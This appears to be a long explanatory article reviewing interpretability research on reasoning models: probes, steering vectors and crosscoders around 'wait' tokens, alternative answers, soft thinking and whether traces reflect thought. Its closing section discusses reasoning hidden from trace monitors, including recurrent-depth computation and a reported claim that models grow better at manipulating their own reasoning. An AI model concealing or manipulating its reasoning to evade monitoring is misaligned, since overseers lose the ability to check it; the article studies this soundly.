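If the control word "Next" works as well as "Wait", the benefit comes from continuing, and the choice between the two words doesn't matter. As with the forced second pass, the experimenter should count wrong answers fixed and right answers lost separately, because a small net change can hide many of both.

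The number of problems matters as much as the control. Suppose an extra "Wait" corrects 6% of all answers and makes 3% wrong, a net gain of 3 points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 95% margin of error on that gain would be about ±11 points. Reducing it to ±3 points would take roughly 380 problems.

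## Examining the model's activations around a "wait"

Adding or banning "wait" changes the text a model writes. With an open model, researchers can also examine the network's activations just before the word and alter them without editing the text.

A network passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each layer produces a new list of several thousand numbers for the token, called its activations at that layer, and the list from the last layer determines the logits. Researchers treat each list as a vector, with a length and a direction.

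Boppana and colleagues used probes to track a model's answer, but probes can also predict whether an answer is right. Steering adds a vector to the activations, usually the difference between two average activations, as with Tsui's conversational-role direction. In *ReflCtrl* (2025), the vector is the average activation in steps where the model reflects minus the average in its other steps. *Reflection Steering* (2026) shortens traces by removing a direction for reflection from the activations, up to a set limit.

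Both techniques can mislead. A probe can read information that the network never uses, and steering can trigger a behaviour that normally arises in some other way.

### Probes that read whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether activations contain information about the correctness of answers that a model reaches partway through a trace. They used five models fine-tuned on R1's traces, plus QwQ-32B, and trained the probes as follows:

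1. Split each trace at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check".
2. Have Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each piece and compare it with the correct one.
3. Record the last layer's activations at the end of the piece.
4. Train a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer is right.

They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles.

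Accuracy is less informative, because most of the answers were right. The same model's probe was 80% accurate on MATH, but 77% of the answers in its training data were right, so labeling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B was 83% accurate but detected almost none of the wrong answers.

The probes also transferred unevenly across datasets. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH reached an AUC of 0.83 on GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. For QwQ-32B, the AUC fell to 0.55 even from MATH to GSM8K.

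Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to cut needless rechecking by ending R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces at the first answer that scored above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens and left accuracy at 88.6%. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a loss of about two problems in 500. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about 5 points less accurate than using the probe at a similar length.

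Much of the text after a high-scoring answer was therefore unnecessary, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections confirm the first answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. However, the probe learned from thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, and the model had no such labels for its own answers. The activations contain enough information to estimate correctness, but the later computation that chooses between "Wait" and an ending may not have access to that estimate.

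A probe for an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did much worse, which may mean that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model.

### Detecting an error without repairing it

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to use a similar signal to improve answers. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUC of 0.95 on complete solutions. The model's stated confidence hardly differed between right solutions, where it averaged 4.87 out of 5, and wrong ones, where it averaged 4.55.

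After only the first step of a solution, a probe reached 0.79, while a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues describe this gap as concealment. But the text classifier used word frequencies and couldn't check calculations, so a more capable classifier might have scored higher on the same text.

They then made four attempts to turn detection into repair.

| Attempt | Result |
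|---|---|
| Subtract the probe's error direction while the model writes | Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points |
| Pick the best of 12 solutions by probe score (3B model) | 62% right, compared with 75% for a majority vote |
| Ask the model to revise its solution | 3 points lower if it always revised, 1 point higher if it revised only wrong answers |
| Replace activations with those from a correct solution (3B model) | Accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and to 0% when they blended the two equally |

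The second row helps explain why an AUC of 0.95 can be of so little use. Across different problems, a probe can score well by recognising hard ones, which the model more often gets wrong. Difficulty doesn't help it pick the best of 12 solutions to the same problem, where it has to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Within single problems, wrong solutions got higher error scores on average, but the difference was moderate for the 3B model (0.48 compared with 0.28) and small for the 14B model (0.50 compared with 0.45).

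Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, but the experiments support only the narrower claim that these particular edits don't repair solutions. Copying activations from another solution also copies everything else they encode about that text, so the collapse is weak evidence about the error signal itself. Subtracting the error direction in a 7B model even appeared to work, raising accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the percentages in that test fit a set of only 15 problems, which would mean 7 right answers instead of 5.

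### A backtracking vector from the base model

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) compares R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for what triggers the "wait". The reasoning model wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. The reasoning model and the base model then both processed these traces.

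For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence, then subtracted the overall average to get a vector. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, so the vector comes from text written before any "wait". They then added each vector to each model's activations and counted how often "wait" and "hmm" appeared.

Both vectors made the reasoning model write these words much more often, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the one from the reasoning model. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

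Ward and colleagues ran five controls on the reasoning model. They added the average activation, added random noise, amplified the existing activations, and steered with vectors for deduction and for restating the problem. All five had much less effect than the backtracking vector. Random noise still produced a few extra "waits", so a small increase after steering isn't evidence that a direction is meaningful.

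They also checked whether the vector simply raises the logit of "wait". They used the logit lens, a standard technique that feeds a vector or a middle layer's activations straight into the network's final step to show which tokens score highest. In this test, the base model's layer-10 vector did not raise the scores of backtracking words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

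More "waits" don't necessarily mean more backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing the keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest steering strengths. Its criteria may be too strict, since Ward and colleagues themselves accepted about 83% of keyword sentences as real backtracking. They didn't measure whether the extra backtracking corrected any errors.

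Counting "wait" also misses corrections that models make without writing the word. On MATH500 problems with an injected error, Phan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on R1's traces gave the right answer in 41 to 59% of cases without correcting the error in the trace.

### Does fine-tuning reuse an existing representation?

Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed a direction the base model already had, partly because the two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would be close to 0.

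But some similarity is expected whatever fine-tuning did, because the reasoning model started from the base model's weights and both vectors came from the same text. The similarity of the two models' vectors for an unrelated contrast would be a useful baseline. The base model was also processing traces by a model that was about to backtrack, and it may have represented something like a doubtful sentence just because that helps predict the next words.

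To show that the reasoning model reuses the direction, an experimenter would also have to remove it and find that the model backtracks less. The available evidence suggests a looser link between the direction and backtracking, since the direction was present through much of the trace and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues propose that the direction is one of several signals. In a summary on the Alignment Forum, they add that their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive.

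Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the wider idea by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds and trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two disagreed on the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The result is a hybrid model, and the share of the accuracy gap that it closes is

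recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent, and the recovery on two benchmarks.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base → hybrid → reasoning, GSM8K | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on traces | 45.6 → 44.0 → 94.3 | −3% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 32% | 15% |
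| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 69.5 → 95.5 → 97.2 | 94% | 60% |

Across three benchmarks, recovery averaged 76% for the four zero-RL models and about 8% for the four models fine-tuned on traces. The paper reports 11% for the second group, which matches its table only if the average includes QwQ-32B, a model with both kinds of training. In two of the zero-RL pairs, random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, so the gains depended on the vectors' directions.

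Venhoff and colleagues conclude that zero-RL mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while fine-tuning on traces adds new ones. This offers little support for the idea that models reuse a base-model behaviour when they write "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had the highest recovery on GSM8K, but it almost never wrote the word in the count by Kou and colleagues. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in which Ward and colleagues found their vector, showed almost no recovery.

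Both results can be true. Fine-tuning may have built a new mechanism for backtracking that uses an old signal as one of its inputs. The low recovery could also mean that the method failed to find the right vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning changes the model more broadly. It models each trace as a series of switches between a few internal states and finds more distinct switching patterns in fine-tuned models than in their base models.

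### Crosscoder features that raise or lower "wait"

To compute a steering vector, the experimenter must choose two groups of text in advance. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, instead found directions automatically by training a crosscoder on the same two Llama models. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activations of both models with one shared list of features.

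For each token, the crosscoder takes the base model's activations a(B) and the reasoning model's activations a(R), both after layer 15, and computes 32,768 feature strengths:

f = max(0, W(B)·a(B) + W(R)·a(R) + b)

Each feature also has one output vector for each model. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations by adding up that model's vectors, weighted by the feature strengths. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises large feature strengths, so most features are zero at any token. If a feature's output vector is much longer for one model than for the other, the feature belongs mainly to that model.

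To find the features that matter for "wait", they cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and measured M, the total probability of all its spellings. A feature's score is the amount by which M falls when its strength is set to zero. If M is 0.30 with the feature and 0.22 without it, the score is 0.08. Testing every feature this way would take 32,768 extra runs per trace, so they estimated all the scores at once from the gradient of M:

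score of feature j ≈ fⱼ · (vⱼ · ∇M)

Here vⱼ is the feature's output vector for the reasoning model. The estimate is reliable only where M changes roughly in proportion to the feature.

Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features with the highest scores, which make "wait" more likely, and the 50 with the lowest, which make it less likely. In the training text, the first group was mostly active on "wait" and "But". The second group was more varied and included a feature for full stops at the end of the reasoning and another for final answers. None of the features that promote "wait" belonged only to the base model. More of the features that suppress it belonged only to the reasoning model than of those that promote it, so fine-tuning may also have taught the model when not to write "wait". They warn that this sorting of features by model is imperfect.

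Next, they amplified and suppressed each of the 100 features at ten strengths in one trace, where the model was looking for three primes that add up to 100. Suppressing features that make "wait" more likely removed the word, while amplifying them often made the model just repeat "WaitWait". Amplifying some of the features that make "wait" less likely caused the model to return to its first approach, express uncertainty or finish with an answer.

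The repetition is less surprising given how large the added vector was. At a strength of 1, it is as long as the activation vector, and they used strengths up to 1.5. Broken text at such strengths can't show what a feature normally does.

They also steered with four features on 100 MATH500 problems, but only for the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole trace damaged the text. Without steering, 81% of the answers were correct.

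| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Raises | 61% | +45% |

Steering with the one feature that promotes "wait" produced the longest traces and lowered accuracy by 20 points. Equally strong steering with the other three did little harm, so they serve as a rough control. One feature can't represent all 50, but the result is a clear reason not to assume that a direction that promotes "wait" also corrects errors.

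Feature labels also need testing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and Liang (2026) examined features from sparse autoencoders, the single-model counterpart of crosscoders. Across 22 setups, 45 to 90% of the candidate "reasoning" features became active when a few associated words were inserted into text that contained no reasoning. A feature that responds to "wait" and "But" may therefore detect the words rather than reconsideration. A simple first check would be to insert "wait" into a recipe and see whether the feature becomes active.

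### From layer to layer before the word

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced how a "Wait" develops within a single step of the network. They applied the logit lens at every layer to the position just before each "Wait", using 535 occurrences from one model and 1,553 from another. They also compared activations after prompts that asked for "detailed" or "concise" reasoning. The table shows the layers in which each kind of word stood out.

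| Words | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 28 layers | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Detailed", "concise" (from the prompt comparison) | 8–15 | 11–22 |
| "But", "however", "so", "therefore" | 16–21 | 23–27 |
| "Wait", "hmm" | 22–27 | 28–35 |

To test whether the earlier layers influence the later ones, Du and colleagues steered the first group of layers towards longer thinking. In the second group, "but" became more probable and "so" less probable. In the third, "Wait" became more probable. Steering towards shorter thinking had the opposite effects. They found the same pattern before "Hmm" and on medical questions. Steering too strongly again made the language collapse, as did steering too many layers.

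The steering results are good evidence that the middle layers influence the choice of "Wait". The evidence for a sequence specific to reflection is weaker, because the analysis doesn't include positions where the model wrote something else. "But" and "so" often open sentences, and they might stand out in the same layers before a sentence that doesn't reconsider anything. The words in the first row may also come partly from the prompts, which contained "detailed" and "concise". Du and colleagues compare the sequence to human metacognition, but the results can be explained without that comparison.

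### Steering a model's confidence

Two studies from 2026 link backtracking to something like confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) started with a word game. In 300 invented conversations, a player edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They averaged Qwen3-8B's layer-21 activations after the player works out the rule and satisfies it, then subtracted the average from before that point.

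On AIME problems, the activations moved sharply towards the low end of this axis just before the model backtracked. Steering towards the high end made the model backtrack less often, and steering towards the low end made it backtrack more often. The axis came from a game without maths, so it is unlikely to be only a detector for the word "wait". Steering towards the high end also reduced how many comments the model wrote in its code, so the axis isn't specific to backtracking. Jiang and colleagues studied backtracking only in this model, and they counted phrases, not corrected errors.

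Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, looked at the moments just after a model proposes an answer. Their three 32B models proposed an answer about six to ten times per trace, but 84 to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. To compute a confidence vector, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then took the difference between high- and low-confidence proposals. They also computed a commitment vector, which is the difference between final and earlier proposals.

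The table shows the results of steering at a single token. In each cell, the first figure is for subtracting the vector and the second is for adding it.

| Model | Vector | Probability of a backtracking word, in points | Stated confidence, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +36, −22 | −3.5, +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +26, −30 | −0.5, +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | +42, −22 | −3.3, +1.0 |
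| Qwen3 32B | Commitment | +40, −24 | −0.6, +0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +40, −34 | −5.2, +0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | +43, −38 | −0.3, +0.3 |

Both vectors changed the probability of backtracking by similar amounts, but only the confidence vector had a large effect on stated confidence. The vectors are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the relevant layers. Since such different edits can produce the same behaviour, a successful edit doesn't show which mechanism the network normally uses. Tsui's conversational-role direction raises the same problem, because "Wait" corrected errors while barely moving the activations along that direction.

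When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence vector after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace shrank by 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting the vector lengthened it by 2,511 tokens. They also tried steering from the first token, using a tenth of the vector's full length to avoid broken text. This shortened traces by 8 to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because some early backtracking had been useful. Starting only after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the average loss in accuracy but shortened traces by just 3 to 10%.

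They also measured how far unsteered activations lay along the confidence vector. In Olmo and Qwen3, this correlated with whether the model stopped after a proposal (0.49 and 0.64). In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the correlation was zero, although steering with the vector worked at least as well there. The measure did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. Low confidence may therefore make "wait" more likely without determining when the model stops. Some traces ended with a remark about how long the problem had taken, then an answer still described as uncertain.

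## Judging whether a model considered the alternatives it lists

A list of top-k alternatives can look like a record of the options a model considered. The argument for reading it that way has three steps:

1. The token "2021" had a probability of 20%, and the model wrote "2024" instead.
2. When an experimenter forces "2021", nearly every continuation names Queen Elizabeth.
3. So the model was weighing Elizabeth against Charles when it wrote the year.

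The first two steps are measurements, but the third doesn't follow from them. Step 1 shows that the model would write "2021" in about one run in five at temperature 1, and step 2 shows what it would write after that. If 95% of the continuations after "2021" name Elizabeth and 5% of the others do, the model would name her in 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23% of runs. That figure measures how likely the model is to give this answer, but doesn't show how it chose.

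A much simpler program could produce the same measurements by looking up how often one phrase followed another in some collection of text. In its table, "2021" might follow "The current year is" 20% of the time, and "Queen Elizabeth II" might follow "2021, so that is" 95% of the time. The entry for the year contains nothing about monarchs, so the program can't be comparing monarchs when it picks a year.

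The word "considered" can stand for three different claims about an answer B, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Disposition: the model sometimes gives answer B | B's share of the continuations sampled from that position |
| Representation: the activations there carry information about B, and later steps use it | A probe that detects B on new questions, and a lower share for B when an edit removes that information |
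| Comparison: the choice depends on how B measures up against A | Information about both answers at once, and a different choice when only the merits of one answer change |

An experimenter could test the third claim on the British head of state example by adding to the prompt, "Suppose that Elizabeth II abdicated in 2019." Both years then lead to Charles, but the prompt still gives no reason to prefer one year over the other. If "2021" keeps its probability of 20%, the choice of year doesn't depend on which monarch follows from it. The year is then a forking token in the original prompt, but the model isn't choosing between monarchs when it picks the year.

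### Tokens are not answers

Some alternatives differ only in wording, like "company" and "company's" in the financial documents, but even such a difference can accompany a different outcome. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) resampled responses to a request that a small reasoning model sometimes refused. The model complied in 70% of continuations when the first sentence started with "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it started with "Alright, so I need to". With ten continuations each, the 30-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 42 points, so it may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' experiment with "Okay" and "To" is stronger evidence that an opening word has lasting effects. But even if the effect on refusals is real, a model would hardly deliberate between "Okay" and "Alright".

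The opposite problem arises when different answers share a first token. Suppose a model naming a monarch would write "King Charles III" in 50% of runs, "King George VI" in 45% and "Queen Elizabeth II" in 5%. The first token is "King" with 95% probability, so its entropy is only 0.29 bits, compared with 1.23 bits for the full answers. The top-k list for that token makes the answer look nearly settled, even though the probability is split almost evenly between two kings.

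### Rhymes planned before the line

A model's activations can also represent a word several tokens before the model writes it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that study, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, its activations had components for "rabbit" and for "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" components, Haiku wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word had therefore affected the wording before it.

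Two candidate rhymes active at the same position come closer to "considering alternatives" than anything in a top-k list. The next token there was "His", and neither rhyme was a plausible continuation. But the stronger candidate can win without the model assessing which is better. If the model's preference shifted with the meaning of the couplet, for instance towards "habit" when the first line was about smoking, that would be evidence that it compared them.

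In the same study, injecting a component for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", could make the model end the line with that word. So an edit that produces an answer doesn't show that the answer was a candidate beforehand. Removing a component that was already active, as with "rabbit", gives better evidence.

The Haiku study relied on a few examples from a closed model. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They computed a steering vector from lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token at the end of the first line. In one couplet, this changed Gemma2 9B's second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except for the models weakest at rhyming, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

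To test whether the middle of the second line also prepared for the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the word again. Even without the first line, every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The experimenters found a similar effect in short answers. Some questions called for a noun that takes "an", such as "eye", and others for one that takes "a", such as "heart". Steering towards the other noun at the question mark changed how often each of the 23 models wrote "a" and "an". A top-k list at the article's position would show both articles but not the noun that influences the choice between them. The experiment shows that a later word can influence an earlier one, but not how many nouns were candidates, because the experimenters supplied the new one.

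### Predicting the unwritten answers

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for information about whole alternative answers. They used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the outcome distribution at each token for Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model without reasoning training.

In their main example, selling a book for 27.50 brings a 10% profit, and the model is asked what profit or loss would come from selling it for 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", the outcome distribution shifted abruptly, and its final answer was a 3% loss.

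Zur and colleagues built a steering vector from 500 responses that ended in "3% profit" and 500 that ended in something else. They added it from a given token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and recorded how far the share of "3% profit" rose above its normal value. Steering worked fairly well up to token 114 and then almost stopped working. On logarithmic scales, the rise correlated with the answer's normal share at 0.57, and the average correlation over four examples was 0.64. They had picked those four because the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten trial runs.

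They conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The data fit that conclusion, but steering would produce much the same pattern if it always multiplied the odds of an answer by the same factor, whatever the activations represent. With a factor of 7.4, an answer with a 40% share would rise to 83%, while one with a 1% share would rise only to 7%. The vector also came from near the end of the responses, where, as they note, the answer had probably already appeared in the text, so it may encode which answer the text has named rather than one still to come.

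Their second experiment used no steering. For ten algebra questions, they trained a probe to predict the outcome distribution at each token from Llama's activations at that token. They trained a second probe to make the same prediction from the activations of Google's Gemma-2 2B as it processed the same text. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and measured distributions at layer 8. A lower value means a more accurate prediction.

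| Prediction based on | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Gemma's activations on Llama's text | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |

The probe on Gemma's activations achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that the probe on Llama's did over always predicting the majority answer. Gemma's activations can't contain information found only in Llama's, so most of the usable information was in the text. The remaining gap may reflect something only Llama's activations carry, as Zur and colleagues suggest, or Llama may represent the text better because it is the larger model. Training both probes to predict Gemma's outcomes as well would help distinguish these explanations. If each model's activations were best at predicting that model's own outcomes, size couldn't explain the gap.

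The low divergences may also overstate how well both probes work. The probes were scored on tokens held out of training, but if those tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens, neighbouring tokens in the training set would have had almost the same outcome distribution.

Kortukov and colleagues trained and tested their probes on separate prompts. They studied four open reasoning models and six behaviours, such as refusing a request or siding with the user, and sampled ten continuations after each sentence to estimate how probable the behaviour was. The probes used the activations at the end of the sentence to predict whether the behaviour was more likely than not, and were right in 64 to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, were much less accurate, especially early in the trace. This supports the doubt about Zur and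 colleagues' vector, which came from equally late text.

A probe can predict refusals well even if the model never compared refusing with complying. The probe needs only one quantity that rises as refusal becomes more likely, and the network might have no separate representation of complying. Kortukov and colleagues also built a method on their probes in which a program, rather than the model, compares alternatives. The program samples several candidate sentences from the model, scores each with the probe and keeps the best.

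*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that activations from before the first reasoning token predict whether a model will call an external tool, and that steering them can reverse the decision. In one steered example, the model used a volume-setting command as if it started playback. A trace can therefore read like deliberation even when an experimenter has already steered the model toward one decision. But the prompt alone often makes a tool call more or less suitable, so an early prediction doesn't mean the trace never matters.

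### Feeding the alternatives back in

Ordinary generation passes only the chosen token to the next step. A technique called soft thinking passes on the alternatives too. Each token enters the network as a vector, its embedding, and soft thinking replaces the chosen token's embedding with a weighted average:

e = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ is its embedding. If "2024" has probability 0.6 and "2021" has 0.4, the next step receives a blend of their embeddings. Researchers hoped this would let the model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel.

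Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that the model mostly follows one alternative. They compared soft thinking with ordinary decoding on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Soft thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
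| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 |

The paper gives an average of 72.1 for soft thinking on the first model, but the eight scores it lists average 71.5. With either figure, soft thinking did worse than sampling in all three models.

To see why, they gave QwQ-32B the blend, the leading token alone, or the runner-up alone, and compared the next-token distributions. The blend's distribution was nearly identical to the leading token's and often almost as different as possible from the runner-up's. They also tested positions where the two tokens led to different continuations, blending them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The logit lens showed signs of both continuations in the first two or three layers, but the leading token's continuation dominated after that.

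*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports the same collapse in QwQ-32B. In checks every 50 steps, the entropy at each layer was indistinguishable between soft thinking and ordinary text. This comparison is weaker than the one using the 0.6 and 0.4 blend, because most positions in a trace have one dominant token, which makes the soft-thinking blend at those positions nearly identical to an ordinary token.

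These results count against the idea that a spread-out next-token distribution is a set of thoughts the model can continue. They are weaker evidence about what the activations contain before the model chooses a token, which in Haiku's case included components for two rhymes. The models had also learned only from single tokens, so a blend of tokens was an unfamiliar input. Adding random noise to the blend's weights raised Wu and colleagues' scores above both soft thinking and ordinary sampling, so the extra information has some use.

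A related method, Coconut, trains a model to feed its activations back as input in place of written reasoning. These activations could in principle hold several reasoning paths. However, *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) found in controlled experiments that neither Coconut nor a similar method, CODI, benefited from training on additional valid solutions to the same question.

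### The dispute over traces as thought

Sometimes a model lists the alternatives in the trace itself, for example by writing that the answer is either Elizabeth or Charles and giving reasons for each. Whether that text is a comparison or only resembles one depends on what a trace is.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026) that calling a model's intermediate text "thoughts" is harmful because it misleads people about how models work and how far to trust them. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) describes their alternative explanation as "prompt augmentation", in which the model learns to add text to its context that makes a right answer more likely, whether or not the text is a valid argument.

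Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, try to say what the tokens do instead. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words carry the work forward, but much of the thinking never reaches the board, and the person may use private abbreviations. In symbols, each step applies the same function M to the text so far and appends the result:

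Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so the program needs the list to reach 42. But the list doesn't explain how the program got there, because it contains the results and not the rule. A different program could add 10 to every entry and write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract 10 whenever it reads the list. An observer who took those entries at face value would get every number wrong. The researchers apply this to phrases such as "I need to reconsider this approach", which the model might use as a code for something else.

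The argument shows that a useful trace needn't be a complete or literal explanation, but not that real traces use a private code. Some evidence suggests that much of their meaning is public. Ballon and colleagues found that one model could use another's unfinished trace, which it couldn't do if the text were in a private code. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a sentence naming a move usually made the model prefer that move. Text with an ordinary meaning can still be accompanied by information a reader would miss, such as what the networks in Im and colleagues' study carried at line breaks and indents.

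The account also helps explain the planned rhyme. Software usually stores the activations from earlier tokens so that later steps can read them, but as Levy and colleagues point out, the network would compute the same activations again from the same text. "Rabbit" can therefore influence the second line before it appears in the text, because each step can recompute it from the first line. The activations behind an unchosen token remain available in the same way, so later steps could in principle use them, but a top-k list doesn't show that they do.

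Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses criticism of traces alongside an OpenAI model's solution of a famous open mathematical problem in a single attempt. The solution shows that the model can solve hard problems, but the dispute is about whether a model's text describes how it solves them.

### Computation between the written tokens

In September 2026, the computation that models do without writing it out became a public controversy. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra, following an earlier report by The Information. In an ordinary network, each token passes through the stack of layers once. With recurrent depth, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block, several times if needed, before moving on to later layers.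 The network produces no text between these passes.

A looped model can still write a trace one token at a time, because the loop runs inside the computation of each token. Kahn therefore overstates the change in describing the final answer as the model's only readable output. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the loops to keep Astra's reasoning legible. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of an article by Raschka, Pachocki said that current frontier models, including Astra, are at most twice as deep as GPT-4. They can therefore do at most about twice as many sequential steps of computation as GPT-4 before writing each token.

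In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's statement of September 6, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on monitoring reasoning traces is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this partly to better pre-training, which makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". He adds that reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use, which OpenAI has to supervise, and that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He doesn't mention recurrent depth. Raschka finds no evidence that the loops made Astra's traces shorter, and thinks a more capable model simply makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

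The methods for studying alternatives reveal less about a looped model. An experimenter with access can still force tokens and resample to measure the model's dispositions, because it has a next-token distribution at every written token. But if the leading answer changes between two passes through the looped block, the model could drop a wrong answer without leaving any sign of it in the text. The experimenter would then have no token to replace and no place to cut the trace.

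To detect such a change, researchers would have to probe the activations after each pass, then edit them to test whether later passes use what the probes find. Outsiders can't do this with Astra. They could start with smaller looped models whose weights are public, such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka discusses in the same article.
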